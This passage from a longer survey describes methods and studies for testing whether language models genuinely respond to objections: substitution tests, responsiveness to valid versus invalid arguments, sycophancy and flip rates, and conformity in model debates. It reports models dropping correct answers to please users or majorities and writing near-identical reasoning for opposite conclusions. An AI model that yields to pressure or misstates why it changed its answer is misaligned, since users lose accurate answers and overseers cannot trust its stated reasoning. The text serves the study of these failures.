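A more direct way to test for dependence is to keep the conversation up to the objection, replace the objection with a different one, and have the model write a new reply. The tester then compares the wording of the two replies and, separately, their conclusions. In their experiments, Lanham and colleagues instead cut transcripts short to test whether an answer depended on the model's own reasoning.

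Here are some swaps for the speed-limit objection, with the results a tester should hope for.

| New objection | Wording of the reply | Estimated effect of the roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| The same objection in different words | Makes the same points | Stays the same |
| A new bypass took away half the traffic that year | Discusses traffic | Changes to reflect the bypass |
| The neighbouring town repainted its buses that year | Explains why this is irrelevant | Returns to 30% |

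A model that always sends Reply B fails as soon as the bypass appears, because neither its wording nor its estimate changes. A model that writes replies like Reply C passes on wording because it mentions the bypass, but its estimate is still 30%. Comparing the conclusions reveals this failure, which the uptake score misses.

In an early version of the test, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, altered the conversations they gave to dialogue systems in ten ways, including removing utterances, reordering them and shuffling their words. Most of these changes had little effect on the systems. Current models are far more capable and can follow long conversations, but *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how users spread a request over several messages, points out that measuring how much earlier messages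 affect an answer still requires running the final prompt with and without them.

Researchers can't rerun a conversation between people in this way. In *DELICHESS*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) recorded 107 groups discussing chess puzzles and labelled what each remark did, such as proposing a move or asking for a reason. They caution that their detailed analyses show only correlations. If one player asks for a reason and another gives one, the second player might have given it anyway.

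### Sampling noise

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two replies to the same objection can differ. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, explain why comparing one reply before a prompt change with one reply after it is unreliable. They collect many replies to each version of the prompt, then measure how similar the replies to the original are to each other and to the replies to the changed version.

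To see whether the difference could be due to chance, they pool all the replies, shuffle them into two new groups and repeat the calculation many times. If 9 of 999 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the original one, the p-value is (1 + 9) / (1 + 999), or 0.01. A tester who tries many objections needs a stricter threshold, because some will seem to matter by chance.

Rauba and colleagues also distinguish control changes, which shouldn't affect the answer, from target changes, which should. In a medical question, a patient's name is a control and their cholesterol level may be a target. In another experiment, they told models to play various roles while answering a healthcare question. GPT-4's answers didn't detectably change when it played a doctor or a nurse, but they did when it played a comedian. Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, did nearly the opposite. Its answers changed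 for three of the four medical roles, which shouldn't have affected them, and for none of the other roles, which should have.

Their measure compares the meaning of whole replies, so it is poor at detecting small but important changes. Two long replies could be almost identical except that one estimates a 30% benefit and the other 10%. A tester should therefore extract the estimate from every reply and compare the estimates separately.

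Another approach keeps the randomness fixed. A program can choose each token by adding a random number from a Gumbel distribution to every candidate's score and picking the highest total. This gives each token exactly the probability the model assigned to it. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how to reuse the same random numbers after changing the input. The model then keeps its original token unless the change has made some other token relatively more likely. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student essays, changing the target score in the prompt while keeping the new essay close to the old one.

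In a substitution test, using the same random numbers to generate both replies would remove many differences that have nothing to do with the objection. This requires control over how the model picks its tokens, which outsiders seldom have with commercial systems. It also becomes less useful once the replies diverge, because those numbers then apply to different sentences.

### Choosing a fair substitute

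Different objections sometimes deserve the same answer. If a user claims that the neighbouring town's crashes fell because of a new statue, and then because of a new flag, the model can reasonably dismiss both in nearly the same words. The similarity is not evidence of simulated engagement. Testers should therefore decide which swaps ought to change the conclusion, preferably before they see any replies. They may disagree on contested questions, and then the test can show that a reply depends on the objection, but not whether it does so correctly.

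A new objection may also differ from the old one in length, tone or confidence. If the bypass objection is angrier than the one about the speed limit, a sycophantic model might lower its estimate because of the anger. Testers can match the objections on these features, or change only the tone as a control. Some experiments on peer debate use a filler control, which replaces an argument with neutral text of the same length.

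The main experiment by Li, Menon and colleagues shows how hard it is to change only one thing. They gave models stories of personal conflict from Reddit, first as accounts by an unnamed narrator, with a request for comments on the narrator's actions, and then as messages from the user that contained only the story. In the second version, the models withheld between 27.7% and 46.3% of the criticisms they had made of narrators, depending on the model. This looks like a failed control because the facts were the same, but some of the criticism may be missing because the second version didn't ask for comments.

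A model could also pass by having a stock answer for each familiar objection, much as Project Debater had 55 prepared rebuttals. Swapping the speed limit for a bypass would then produce another suitable reply from the list. A tester can make this harder by keeping the objection and changing a detail in it. Suppose the user says that crashes fell by 20% at junctions where only the speed limit changed. By subtraction, the roundabout accounts for 10 percentage points. If the tester changes the 20% to 5%, the model's estimate should rise to about 25 points, and at 30% it should fall to roughly zero. A prepared paragraph about speed limits would give the same estimate all three times.

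## Revision, or whether a position moves for a reason

A model whose estimate rises and falls with the user's figures has passed a demanding test, but most conversations include no such figures. A reader can still check whether the model changed its mind after an objection, though this alone is a poor marker of genuine inquiry. A sycophantic model changes its answer whenever somebody objects, and a statistician who hears a bad argument about coin flips is right to keep hers.

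Many tests of sycophancy nevertheless count flips (changes from one answer to another). *FIGS* (2026) applied one such test, SYCON, to 55 conversations in which the user brings valid new evidence and the model should revise its position. SYCON recorded a flip in 25 of them, and the paper's own judge found no fault with 14 of those. The paper acknowledges that SYCON was not intended for this use.

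A flip rate also depends on what the tester writes. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 replays with eleven models. Each replay contained a question, an answer the model had committed to, and one scripted line from the user. A matched control left out the line. Some lines asserted the opposite answer, and others only challenged the model's answer. The models' rankings under the two kinds of line were almost unrelated. On questions with a true answer, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without writing out any reasoning.

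### Measuring responsiveness to reasons

A tester can measure responsiveness to reasons by giving a model good and bad arguments against its answers and comparing how often it changes them:

Responsiveness = P(change | valid argument) − P(change | invalid argument).

An argument is valid here if it gives a good reason to change the answer, and invalid if it doesn't, however convincing it sounds. Suppose two hypothetical models each face 100 valid and 100 invalid arguments.

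| | Changes after valid arguments | Changes after invalid arguments | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Model Y | 45% | 5% | 40 points |

Model X accepts invalid arguments almost as readily as valid ones, so it may not be more open-minded than Model Y, even though it changes its mind more than twice as often and accepts more of the valid arguments. Only 55% of its changes follow a valid argument, compared with 90% of Model Y's. Model X's acceptance rate is 10 points higher for valid arguments than for invalid ones, but chance alone could explain that gap, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 24 points. The interval for Model Y's gap runs from about 29 to 51 points.

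Models sometimes change an answer just because someone asks again. Such changes should raise both rates by similar amounts, so subtracting one rate from the other removes most of their effect.

A model that always changes its mind gets the same score, zero, as one that never does, so a tester should report the two rates as well as the difference. The arguments must also be new to the model. If it had already allowed for the speed limit when it recommended a roundabout, it has no reason to change its recommendation when a user mentions the limit. A change in the strength of a claim should also count as a revision, as it does in Reply A.

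*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines two rates that are close to the two halves of this measure. "Unsupported-yielding" is how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back without new information. "Rational-updating" is how often a model corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. Subtracting the first rate from the second would probably make most models look better than they are, because the two rates come from different questions. A model is likely to be less sure of the answers it got wrong, and may change more of them whatever anyone says. A fairer test would also include bad arguments about the questions the model got wrong, each supporting a different wrong answer.

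As the title warns, making a model less sycophantic can make it worse at accepting corrections. The measure would show this. If extra training cut Model Y's rates from 45% and 5% to 20% and 0%, the model would never yield to a bad argument, but its responsiveness would halve, from 40 points to 20.

### Bad arguments without social pressure

A user who writes "I think you're wrong" gives the model a social reason to defer, even without an argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that pressure and keep only the argument. They took 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test covering 57 subjects, and had models write arguments of one to ten sentences for the wrong options. In a fresh session, a model first answered a question normally. If its answer was right, the researchers showed it one of the arguments, introduced only as reasoning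 for another choice, and asked again.

The seven models varied widely in how often they abandoned correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, abandoned 97.3% of them, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, and Qwen3.5-35B, the steadiest, abandoned 17.5%. Longer arguments made little difference on average. The flip rate was 48.4% for one-sentence arguments and 50.2% for ten-sentence arguments.

The researchers didn't test whether models correct wrong answers when given valid arguments, so their figures cover only the second half of the responsiveness measure. Those figures still limit the total score. On questions like these, Llama-3.1-8B could score at most 2.7 points even if it accepted every valid argument, while Qwen3.5-35B could score up to 82.5.

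In another condition, the researchers told the model that it had written the argument in an earlier session. Every model flipped more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. The arguments were identical, so their content doesn't explain the extra flips.

Flip rates also varied by subject, from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that a model can check a mathematical answer, whereas plausible counterarguments are easier to construct in the humanities. They had switched off the models' reasoning modes, which limited how much the models could check.

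Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, used a different control to separate the effect of content from sycophancy. The study used 132 one-sentence arguments on 30 contested questions about history, politics and religion, and each question's arguments all supported the same side. Five models each answered every question 50 times with and without the arguments, and the study counted the majority response. When Llama 3.3 70B had to answer yes or no, it took the side the arguments supported on 3 of the 30 questions without arguments and on 13 with them. With arguments from a different question in the same category, it took that side on 2.

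Cisneros-Velarde concludes that the content of the arguments matters more than sycophancy. The control shows that the arguments have to be relevant to the question, but a user who lists irrelevant arguments has not revealed a view on it, so a sycophantic model would have nothing to agree with. Weak arguments for the same side would make a better control, because they reveal the same view and differ only in quality.

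### Pressure without new reasons

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, did roughly the opposite of *Who Flips?*, keeping the pressure but supplying almost no argument. Eight models, with reasoning switched off, first answered a question. In each of the next three turns, the user pushed a particular answer in fixed, increasingly direct wording, such as "pretty sure the answer is X". If the question had a known answer, the user always pushed a wrong one.

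Each conversation had 13 versions. One contained only the fixed words. Eight put a lead-in before those words that used a fallacy, such as an appeal to authority or popularity, and four used a lead-in with an emotion, such as joy or despair. Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, fallacies in 12.9% and emotional appeals in 13.2%.

Because no version contained a good argument, the result is equally consistent with models that recognized the fallacies and models that ignore reasons altogether.

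Whether the model adopted the user's answer depended far more on what that answer was than on how the user pushed for it. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model's last reply adopted the user's answer, excluding those in which its first reply already had.

| What the user pushed | Adopted by the last reply |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle, refuted by one clue | 6.4% |
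| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle, refuted only by combining 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

The easy and hard puzzle questions came in pairs that shared the same clues, so the difference between them reflects how hard the user's claim was to check. Replies that resisted the claim often included the check, for instance by quoting the clue that contradicted the user.

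Yang and colleagues also distinguished models that gave up an answer they could reach from models that had no reliable answer. On hard puzzle questions, a model conceded in 3.5% of conversations when it usually solved the question and in 35.5% when it could hardly ever solve it. Much of the apparent sycophancy in flip rates on hard problems is therefore a model following the only party that sounds certain, which may be unwise but differs from abandoning a known answer to please someone.

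Two of the models were retested with maximum reasoning. On hard puzzle questions, the share of conversations in which the model adopted the wrong answer fell from 19.2% to zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 12.5% to zero for GPT-5.6 Luna. On personal choices, where a model can't check the user's claim, reasoning helped less consistently. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at about 90%.

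A comparison with *Who Flips?* suggests that wrong arguments make models abandon correct answers more often than insistence does. The eight models hardly ever gave up a simple fact under pressure, but even the steadiest model in *Who Flips?* abandoned more than a sixth of its correct answers in response to arguments that could come up in any discussion. The two studies used different models and questions, though, and many MMLU questions are harder than a simple fact. If the difference is real, many flips come from misjudging arguments rather than from deference, and training a model to be less deferential may not prevent them.

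### Distance, ownership and numbers

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, studied what makes models change their positions on moral questions, using 78 dilemmas such as whether to break a promise to prevent serious harm. Models answered on a scale from 1 to 7. For most models, the researchers could read the probability of each answer, so they could detect a shift even when the answer stayed the same.

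Their first experiment varied how far an argument's position was from the model's own. The models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards positions one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards those four or more points away. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for how persuasive another model judged each argument to be. A model that discounts a position for being far from its own may reject a legitimate correction.

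The researchers then varied who was said to hold a view. They took a position the model had not favoured and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o came to prefer the position 91% of the time when told it was its own previous answer, 44% when told it was the user's and 17% when told it was another AI's. Newer models were less susceptible, and for GPT-5.4 the gap between its own supposed answer and another AI's was only 5 percentage points. *Who Flips?* reports a similar result, so testers should be aware that an earlier answer in the conversation can pull a model towards consistency, whatever reasons it has since been given.

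The last experiment placed a model among three peers, copies of itself that argued for positions the researchers had assigned. The two less capable models lost confidence steadily as more peers opposed them. The five more capable models held their positions when two peers opposed them and one agreed, and three of the five were most confident in that situation. When all three peers were opposed, the less capable models gave in 91.5% of the time and the more capable ones 41.5% of the time.

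Wang and Koch argue that distance, ownership and headcount are not evidence. This is too strong as a general rule, since several independent witnesses are better evidence than one. Here the peers were copies with assigned views, so their number wasn't evidence, but a model without this information could reasonably have given it some weight.

### What changes when models debate opinions

Peer debate might seem a natural place to find genuine inquiry, because models have to answer one another's arguments. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) examined committees of two or three models discussing 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Some committees had three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, while others had three related OpenAI models or a mix of Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

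Each member first chose one of the survey's answers and wrote a paragraph defending it. The members then took turns replying to one another. For every turn, Qian assigned a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile instruction to stress-test the other position, or no instruction about tone. With each reply, the member also reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering and restated its own choice and position, but the others saw only the reply.

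Qian measured five things, which the paper calls layers.

| Layer | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agreement a member reports | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones |
| B | The agreement an outside model finds in the reply's text | The same level as the member reported in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| C | Whether the member's choice changes in a turn | Changed in 4.1–5.2% of turns |
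| D | How strongly the member supports its choice and its earlier reasoning | The choice stayed close to certain, while support for the reasoning sometimes softened |
| E | Whether the final choice differs from the first | Unchanged in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

The instructions therefore changed what the models said to each other far more than what they concluded. This also limits what a reader can infer from expressed disagreement. A hostile instruction reliably produced critical replies, but the critic's own answer hardly ever changed.

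Layer D includes a filler control, in case any extra text would alter a model's response. Qian showed Qwen and Inkling the discussion with either the peer's real argument or a procedural sentence repeated to about the same length, and asked them to rate their own earlier position from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The effect of the argument is

Δ = μ(argument) − μ(filler), with μ = Σ k · p(k),

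where p(k) is the probability that the model gives the rating k. A model with an 80% chance of answering 7 and a 20% chance of answering 6 has a μ of 6.8.

When a peer had pushed back and Qwen still disagreed, its average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument. Its most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases after pushback, but in only 1 of 87 after strong agreement. So Qwen's rating depended on what its peer had written, while Inkling's barely moved.

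The filler control applies only to these ratings. To see whether the models became less sure of their chosen answers, Qian compared probabilities from one turn to the next. This comparison can't isolate the effect of a single argument. After pushback, the probability of the chosen answer rose by 3.0 percentage points for Qwen and fell by 1.3 for Inkling.

The probability Qwen gave its chosen answer changed much more before the debate was properly under way. It was 45.9% when Qwen saw only the question, and 93.0% once the text included the answer it had given. Qian attributes the jump to having stated an answer at all. If that's right, models may keep their positions in a debate partly because the text includes their earlier answers, which fits the results on ownership.

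In a further experiment, Qian secretly told one member to oppose whatever it was answering. The other member then reported leaning toward disagreement in 76.0% of cases, up from 25.7% in the ordinary debates. But it changed its own choice in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% before.

### Whether Qian's models were stubborn

The low rate of change partly reflects how little the models disagreed. Even without an instruction about tone, members strongly agreed with 64.7% to 92.4% of the messages they answered, and support for a position gives a member no reason to change it. A rough calculation from Qian's breakdown of two-member debates suggests that members changed their choice in about one in five turns after pushback when the models came from the same company, and about one in nine when they came from different companies. Nearly all these changes came in replies that stated at least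 partial agreement with the criticism.

Readers can also miss a sensible revision when the choice stays the same. Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed with a survey statement that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl, but Terra challenged two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both criticisms, rewrote its reasoning and kept its answer, much as the model does in Reply A.

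In another debate, a member changed its answer after a peer pointed out something it had not considered, which was how people ordinarily read the survey question. Qian suggests that models with the same knowledge and the same prompt seldom have new information to exchange, and recommends giving them different information or tools. Qian hasn't tested this recommendation, but following it would make it easier to distinguish a model that ignores reasons from one that never received a new one.

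### Debates about logic puzzles

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses puzzles with one correct solution. Each character is a knight, who always tells the truth; a knave, who always lies; or a spy, who may do either. The models have to work out who is who from the characters' statements about one another. Each model first proposed a full solution. The group then discussed one character at a time, and after each discussion every model could revise its view of that character. A majority vote decided the final answer.

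The researchers proposed three criteria for an effective debate:

- **Inclusive deliberation.** Models respond to each other's arguments, and a majority doesn't silence a minority that is right.
- **Rationale over assertion.** Positions change because an argument is valid, and not because a speaker is confident or many others agree.
- **Advancement of understanding.** Models correct errors by exchanging reasons, and don't merely pool independent guesses.

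The criterion about rationale is close to responsiveness to reasons, and the puzzles make it possible to check.

After debate, the share of groups with a completely correct solution rose from 17.3% to 69.3% in four-character puzzles and from 3.3% to 36.0% in eight-character puzzles. These gains can't all be credited to the exchange of reasons, because going through the characters one by one might have helped a model working alone. The researchers varied six features of the debates, including group size and the order of discussion, but never removed the other models' arguments.

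Whether a model corrected itself depended heavily on whether the majority was right. Models that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%. Overturning a wrong majority was rare, but it contributed more to a group's final accuracy than any other kind of change.

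To find out whether models followed good arguments, Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rate the soundness of each argument from 1 to 4. They called a model's behaviour rational if the model followed an argument rated 3 or 4, whether its own or a peer's. Rational behaviour led to the right answer more than 90% of the time, and irrational behaviour mostly less than 55% of the time. Part of this gap is almost inevitable, because arguments that a competent judge considers sound usually lead to correct answers. Still, the result confirms that the models often failed to use a sound argument that was available to them.

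Across debates, the accuracy of the first proposals was the strongest predictor of final accuracy. Neither a second pass through the characters nor letting models see each other's confidence made a significant difference. Groups did better when they started without a clear majority, perhaps because there was less to conform to.

### Conformity in peer debate

In other experiments, debate made some answers worse. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into groups of three and gave them questions on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. After two rounds, accuracy on the common-sense questions had fallen in every group. The group with one Llama and two Mistrals dropped from 40.0% to 28.0% on general knowledge but improved from 61.0% to 64.8% in mathematics.

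Models that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model shared it. Wynn and colleagues then told the models they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, but this didn't significantly reduce the changes from right to wrong.

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines disagreement collapse as a case where at least one model starts with the right answer but the group fails to agree on it by the end. This happened in 86.4% of such disagreements about common-sense questions between two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, and in 49.4% with three copies.

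Another model, GPT-5 mini, scored each debater on whether it echoed the others without independent reasoning. These sycophancy scores correlated strongly with how often debaters gave up correct answers (r = 0.902). But the scoring instructions defined sycophancy partly as changing a response to match others, so some of the correlation follows from the definition.

Yao and colleagues also instructed debaters to behave anywhere between a "troublemaker", who disagrees readily, and a "peacemaker", who seeks harmony. Groups of extreme peacemakers generally did worst, and mixtures of the two roles often did best. The effects were small, however. Two copies of Qwen3-32B scored only between about 82% and 84% on common-sense questions.

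These models changed their minds too easily, whereas Qian's hardly changed theirs. Newer models may be steadier, as some of Wang and Koch's results suggest, but the instructions also differed. Wynn and colleagues asked each model to use the other solutions "as additional advice" and give "an updated answer", which encourages a change. Qian's models restated their choice while writing a reply to someone else. A rate of change measured under one set of instructions is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model would change its mind under another.

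### Opinion questions and known answers

When a question has a known answer, a tester can label each change of position as a correction or a mistake. That is how Wynn and colleagues could tell that debate was doing harm. On an opinion question, counting changes shows only whether positions moved. Qian's results support the claim that the models' talk changed more than their choices, but they can't show that the models should have changed those choices more often. On some survey questions, such as the one about boys and university, a model has little reason to reconsider its answer.

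Opinions still rest on premises that a tester can check. Suppose a model argues for later school start times because a trial found that pupils slept an hour longer. One user correctly points out that the trial found a gain of only ten minutes. Another objects, just as confidently, that the trial took place on a Tuesday. Only the first objection should weaken the model's argument, and a tester can see this without deciding when schools should open. Testers can therefore measure responsiveness on opinion questions too, provided they check the strength of the model's claim as well as its final choice.

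Known answers also have a limitation, because a model can move to the right answer for a bad reason. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examined AI judges that corrected their wrong assessments of a piece of work after receiving a cue. In 33% of these corrections, the judge then found decisive new evidence, in 38% it reweighed the evidence it already had, and in 29% it simply trusted the cue. Measures meant to stop the judges from being misled suppressed helpful changes more than harmful ones.

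A model's written reasoning may not show whether its position moved for a reason. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning models wrote when they gave opposite answers to the same item under two experimental conditions. In the 71 such pairs, the two texts were 96% as similar as in pairs where the answer stayed the same. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. The other models gave nearly the same argument for opposite conclusions.

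## Whether a model can defend its argument under critical questions

Even when people disagree about the right answer, as they do about many moral dilemmas, a tester can examine how well a model defends its argument. Argumentation theorists have developed standard challenges for testing different types of argument.

### Argument schemes and their questions

An argument scheme is a common pattern of everyday argument, such as an analogy or an appeal to an expert. Walton, Reed and Macagno catalogued dozens of them in a 2008 book. These arguments are defeasible, meaning that a person can reasonably accept the conclusion for now but may have to give it up later. In a passage quoted in *Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic* (2010), Walton writes that someone who accepts the premises has a good reason to accept the conclusion, but shouldn't accept it uncritically. Each scheme therefore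 comes with critical questions, standard challenges that anyone making that type of argument must be able to answer.

One scheme is the argument from consequences. Applied to the roundabout, it runs as follows:

- If the town builds a roundabout, there will be fewer crashes.
- Fewer crashes would be good.
- So the town should build a roundabout.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, list templates for the questions that go with each scheme. Filled in for the roundabout, the questions for this one are:

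- If the town builds a roundabout, will there be fewer crashes?
- What evidence supports this claim?
- How likely are the consequences?
- What other consequences should the town take into account?

The user's objection about the speed limit is a specific version of the question about evidence. Reply A answers it with the figures from junctions where only the speed limit changed. Reply B doesn't answer any of the four questions.

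The scheme determines which questions a tester asks. The model could have presented the same advice as practical reasoning, in which the town has a goal and a roundabout is a means to it. The tester would then ask whether the goal conflicts with other goals and whether some other action, such as cutting the speed limit, would achieve it more efficiently.

Critical questions are a promising test because they follow from the argument the model gave. The model ought to be able to answer them, and the tester doesn't need to know the right verdict. A model that assembled a plausible paragraph from familiar phrases might have nothing to add when someone challenges a particular step.

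Good answers to critical questions don't fix a bad type of argument. The philosopher Christoph Lumer thinks many of the catalogued schemes are fallacious if the aim is to reach true beliefs. In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, he complains that Walton and his colleagues didn't develop the schemes systematically with that aim in mind.

### The four phases

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, used critical questions to build a four-phase test of moral reasoning. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas, drawn from a collection called MoralChoice, in which neither action is clearly better.

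1. **Verdict.** The model reads a dilemma and gives a verdict in its own words. The researchers keep the reasoning it wrote beforehand and the justification it gave in its reply, and put each through the remaining phases separately.
2. **Scheme classification.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the most prominent scheme in the text, normally from a list of 13, and rewords that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
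3. **Defence.** The model under test answers the questions. It usually can't see its earlier reasoning by this point, so the researchers paste that text back into the conversation.
4. **Scoring.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score the answers independently. A person settles any disagreement about whether a defence failed.

The scores use three criteria from Trudy Govier, the philosopher who argues that all argument is partly adversarial. Someone might ask, for example, for evidence that a roundabout would reduce crashes.

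- **Acceptability:** it is reasonable to believe the premises. "Nobody has ever crashed at a roundabout" fails.
- **Relevance:** the premises bear on the conclusion. "A roundabout would look attractive" fails.
- **Sufficient grounds:** the premises together give enough reason to accept the conclusion. "One roundabout had no crashes last month" may be true and relevant, but it isn't enough.

Sufficient grounds is the hardest criterion to meet because it requires relevant premises, and even premises that are both acceptable and relevant may not be sufficient.

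The judges score each answer on each criterion as 1 (not met), 2 (partly met) or 3 (fully met), and the researchers convert each score *s* to a scale from 0 to 1 with (s − 1)/2. The judges then score the defence as a whole on similar criteria, and it fails if it gets the lowest score on any of them. The judges also rate whether the model kept a stable position, but this rating doesn't affect the average or whether the defence fails.

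Each model could have 800 scored cells (200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges), for a total of 7,200 across nine models. Of these, 400 were missing because GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted and another 22 because of refusals and formatting errors, leaving 6,778.

The judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because only 18.2% of cells contained a failure, and two judges who each failed that share at random would agree about 70% of the time. Agreement was only about 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, which together accounted for two thirds of the failures.

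### How the models did

| Model | Average score | Cells with a failure | Stability of position | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | 0.90 | Not available |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 0.81 | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 0.86 | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 0.91 | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 0.53 | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 0.91 | 78.5% |
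| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 0.91 | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 0.72 | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 0.62 | 58.0% |

Every model averaged well above 0.5, the score for partly meeting the criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could average 0.79 and still fail more than half the time because a single score at the bottom of the scale is enough to fail.

Failures of relevance were below 0.5% on every model. Staying on topic therefore reveals almost nothing about how well a model can defend itself.

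Most failures involved grounds or the sufficiency of the whole defence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on overall sufficiency in 51.1% of its cells, and Llama 3.3 failed on the grounds of at least one answer in 46.9%. Some of Llama's failures may have been technical, because it often didn't follow the instructions for marking where its answer began, and the software then treated its whole reply as reasoning.

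The judges gave only 2.1% of cells the lowest score for stability, which meant that the model had contradicted or abandoned its original argument. The models' averages suggest that roughly 38% of cells got the middle score, for hedging or weakening the original position.

### Hedging and the judges' taste for confidence

Defences with weak grounds were about as long as the strongest ones, with a median of 738 words compared with 767. But they contained more words such as "might", "perhaps" and "could", at 13.4 per 1,000 words compared with 8.8 in the other defences. Expressions of doubt such as "I think" or "unclear" appeared in 27.1% of them, compared with 18.7% of the others.

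Henselmans and colleagues conclude that models score low mostly because they qualify a claim when someone challenges it. But the judges may also score hedged prose lower because of its style. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 504 research papers in a confident style and in a hedged one, keeping the scientific content the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the judges in the moral test, scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hedged version higher for 6%. Merely adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models tested this way, which included the newer GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.4. An earlier study, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), found a bias against expressions of uncertainty in every model judge it tested.

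The hedged papers differed from the confident ones much more than the weak moral defences differed from the others, so the bias may explain only part of the result. Researchers could find out how much by removing the hedges from the weak defences, changing nothing else, and having the judges score them again. Until they do, the amount of hedging is a poor marker of simulated engagement.

A model judge's good record at spotting fallacies wouldn't show that it can assess an argument's grounds. Many fallacies are bad uses of an argument scheme that people can also use well. For example, an appeal to expert opinion is fallacious when the expert knows nothing about the subject. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026), annotators examined 183 items that four benchmarks label as free of fallacies, and found only 3 that contained a good argument using one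 of the schemes behind the fallacies. A model could therefore do well on such tests by recognising the scheme, without judging whether the argument is good.

### Why the scheme changed

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the same scheme in a model's reasoning and its justification on only 58% to 80% of dilemmas, depending on the model. The most common scheme, at about 72% of the reasoning texts and 67% of the justifications, was value-based practical reasoning, which recommends an action because it serves a goal that some value supports. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning texts to 16% of the justifications.

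Henselmans and colleagues call this "rhetorical recoding". They think models move towards whatever is easiest to defend in a short reply, and that consequences, which involve particular people and outcomes, look more like an argument than values do. If so, someone who reads only the replies will overestimate how much a model reasons from consequences.

Some of the mismatches are probably labelling errors. "A roundabout would prevent injuries" could belong to either scheme, depending on whether the reader takes preventing injuries as a goal or a result. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a model that labelled the type of the main argument in legal submissions matched the human labels only 50% of the time. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), three models sorted persuasive messages into 41 strategies, and agreement between each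 pair was only fair to moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.38 to 0.54).

Since one scheme is so common, about half the pairs would match even if the two labels were unrelated. Llama's 58% is not far above that. Researchers could estimate the judge's labeling error by having it label the same text twice. Random errors wouldn't explain why arguments from consequences became more common, but the judge might also read short texts differently from long ones, which could explain it.

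A real change of scheme can be honest. A person may decide out of loyalty to a friend and then explain the decision by its effects, and both reasons may have counted. The change becomes a problem when the justification omits the reason that decided the matter, as Sara's did when she showed Michael only the weaker of her two arguments.

### Reasoning did better than justification

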